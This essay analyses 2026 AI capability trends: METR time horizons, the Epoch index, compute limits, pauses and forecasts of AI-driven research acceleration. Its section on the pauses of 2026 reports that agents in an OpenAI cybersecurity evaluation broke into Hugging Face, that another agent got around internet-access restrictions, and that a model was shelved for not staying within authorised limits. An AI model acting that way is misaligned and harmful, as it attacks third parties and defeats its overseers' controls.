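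This is expected on a semi-log plot, because multiplying every task length by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning its strongest people to the hardest tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

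This may explain part of the fast growth since 2024. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, in the range where longer tasks really are harder, it doubled about every 113 days. Each rate is based on only two models, but even the slower one is much faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

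### A straight line on another scale

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model's chance of success on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's score and the benchmark's difficulty. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In September 2026, Epoch put the recent rise at about 14 points a year, so progress on this index is linear.

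METR's exponential and Epoch's straight line are compatible because Epoch's index behaves like a logarithm of task length. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. A rise of fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. This is very close to METR's doubling time since 2023, but some of the agreement is expected because the five-point rule comes from the same models.

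AI capability grows exponentially when measured by task length but not when measured in index points, and neither unit is obviously the right one. A change in the growth rate matters more for a forecast than the choice of unit, and it shows up on both scales. If the index speeds up to 28 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 65 days instead of every 130.

### The lag between developers

AI developers resemble civilisations of different ages, except that their head starts last months. Epoch has estimated that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The formula for the capability gap, 2^(D/T), turns a lag D and a doubling time T into a ratio of time horizons:

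| Lag | Gap at 196 days | Gap at 131 days | Gap at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 6.9 | 17 |

At the middle growth rate, open models can do tasks about half as long as those the leading models can do. If growth speeds up while the lag stays at four months, the gap in task length widens.

The formula assumes that the follower would have grown at the same rate without the leader. But AI developers learn from one another's papers, products and former staff, and some train their models on the output of rivals' models. A four-month lag may therefore reflect how long copying takes, and if the leaders stopped, the followers might slow down too.

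Public releases also understate the lead. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes three internal Anthropic models that are better than any the public has seen. If the leading developer withholds its best model for three months, a four-month lag in public releases is really seven months, and the gap at the middle rate is 3.1 instead of 1.9.

A single ratio also doesn't show differences between fields. On Epoch's separate scores for each field, GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. If scores rise 14 points a year, OpenAI would be about 11 weeks behind in software while leading overall. If software ability is what speeds up AI research, the company with the lower overall score could advance faster.

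### When systems outgrow the tests

AI has already outgrown one part of its environment, the tests that measure it. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated a few weeks after releasing it. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

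In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the tests only look exhausted because the threshold is a 50% success rate. He argues that models still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%, and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. He is right that the same tasks can still separate models at a stricter threshold. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar on its tasks, and that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more short tasks, each free of errors.

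Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are expensive. If METR wanted 30 tasks of 160 hours each and had three people complete every one, the timing alone would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of one person's work. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, METR would need tasks twice as long about four months later. An evaluator whose budget grows more slowly than the time horizon will fall behind.

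METR responded in November with new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but mostly on tasks whose results a computer can check. Developers train models on tasks with automatic scoring, so progress on these tasks is probably faster than progress in general.

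Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch. Six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, attempted tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Chips and power

The growth of AI has depended on exponential growth in computing power, which cannot continue at its present rate for long. Epoch put the power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the capacity of the largest site doubled every year, then in just under twelve years it would need as much electricity as the whole world generates today. Reaching ten times that amount would take only about three more years.

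Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to a version of the idea-production equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. The exponent on A corresponds to φ and is below 1, so after a short adjustment A's growth rate is λ/β times E's.

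Because the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The line showed some signs of flattening at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

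The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require falls within the slow period.

The forecast depends on the assumption that compute, not the number or quality of researchers, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. When they add labour to the equation, progress depends on a weighted average of growth in compute and growth in labour, so a rapid increase in AI systems that do research could make up for some of the lost compute.

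### The pauses of 2026

Limits on compute may slow AI down, and developers can also choose to slow it down. Peter Russell holds that nobody can stop acceleration, but two leading companies briefly tried to in August and September 2026.

In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked the AI company Hugging Face and broke in. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that after the attack it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

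In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader stop. The Press Trust of India reported that the stop covered training, evaluation and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

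One reading is that these pauses refute Peter Russell. Companies in a fierce race chose to give up training time and a product launch before any law required it. They also shifted effort toward safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update, reports that the working weeks the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident.

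The other reading is that the pauses were too short and too narrow to slow progress much. A two-week pause lowers the time horizon at every later date by only about 7% if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and by 10% if it doubles every 89 days. Each company also paused separately, after an accident, while others carried on. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents, measured at list prices, was 62% higher in October than in September.

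The second reading fits the growth data better, but it does not establish Peter Russell's claim. The pauses show that a developer can interrupt training within days and that sustaining the interruption is harder. They cannot show that a long or industry-wide stop would fail, because the companies never attempted one.

Proposals for pacing AI development were more detailed by December. thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* covers a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what legislation should contain, and a proposal by OpenAI to track progress by how well its models predict text before any specialised training. A common measure would let rivals or regulators check whether development had slowed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that independent evaluators such as METR currently get only the access that company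 policies allow.

### Whether AI research steepens the curve

Peter Russell's principle that innovation breeds innovation would apply most directly to AI systems that improve AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

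Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

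If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI use alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Readers cannot check this share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The remaining evidence is mixed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

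METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

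METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up. This is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' equation, in which the time horizon can grow twice as fast only if total research compute does too. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, or AI labour may have begun to matter, as in the extended version of the equation, but the public evidence does not show which.

Doubling the growth rate makes an exponential steeper, but growth becomes hyperbolic only if the rate keeps rising as the models improve. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report described the feedback between output, population and ideas, separates these two outcomes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

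He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Suppose that doubling capability multiplies research labour by 2^u, and that doubling labour with compute fixed multiplies total effort by 2^v. The idea-production equation then gives hyperbolic growth if φ + uv is above 1.

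For example, if φ is 0.5, u is 1 and v is 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and growth is hyperbolic. If v is instead 0.4, because researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments, the sum is 0.9 and the percentage growth rate gradually falls. The outcome depends on a small difference in v, which nobody has measured well.

Davidson thinks METR's findings raise u considerably. They also rule out the strictest views on compute, under which extra labour would not have doubled the pace. Compute could still become the limit once labour has grown much more. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its view on this several times during the assessment.

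### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help, grouped by how long a person would need. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

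Using OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks would be 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that this 80% horizon grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than METR's trend implies.

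A rough calculation suggests that Naam is right about the 80% level but that the 50% level looks very different. METR's success curve has two unknowns, H and b, so OpenAI's two success rates for each month determine it. The calculation treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
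| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Steepness b | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete with 50% success grew almost as fast on real work as it does for models on METR's tasks, although from a much lower level. The length they can complete with 80% success barely grew. Their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer, because they gained more on long tasks than on short ones. They can now finish some jobs that take a person most of a day but still fail at a fair number of short ones.

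The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, though the October value agrees with Naam's. If the pattern is real, Marcus's complaint about reliability matters more inside an AI company than on METR's tests. A researcher who must check every result saves less time than one would expect from the 50% horizon. But failed attempts do little harm when a computer can check them.

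### Current forecasts

The assumed growth rate determines most forecasts. The table shows when models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours). The first three rows start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and the last two are the forecasts of Whitfill and colleagues.

| Assumption | One-month tasks |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | January 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | June 2027 |
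| Doubling every 196 days | February 2028 |
| Compute keeps growing at its past rate | 2029 |
| Compute growth slows after 2028 | 2033 |

The fourth row gives a later date than the third, although both use a doubling time of about seven months, because Whitfill and colleagues started from the lower horizons of 2025. All five dates refer to tasks like METR's. On OpenAI's real tasks, a horizon of 133 minutes in October 2026 that doubled every five months would reach one month around mid-2029.

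The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has predicted some of the fastest growth. *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025, described an explosion of machine intelligence starting in 2027. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his forecasts to later dates, but Mother Jones quotes him as writing after METR's assessment that the explosion will happen "in 2027 after all".

The scenario's accuracy so far depends on the measure used. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds that the speed-up of research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right. The scenario assumed that a large speed-up would require systems able to work alone for months, but Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of their speed-up comes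 from AI helping people. Confirming one part of the scenario is therefore weak evidence for the rest.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates a different series, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic said in September that this share was 26%, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Todd projects that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share cannot pass 100%, so it has fewer than two doublings left, and the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate.

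Other forecasters expect much slower progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

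The survey's definition partly explains why its forecast is later than 2027. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could speed up research enormously and still fall short of that standard in teaching or law. But these experts have also been too cautious about narrower measures, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.
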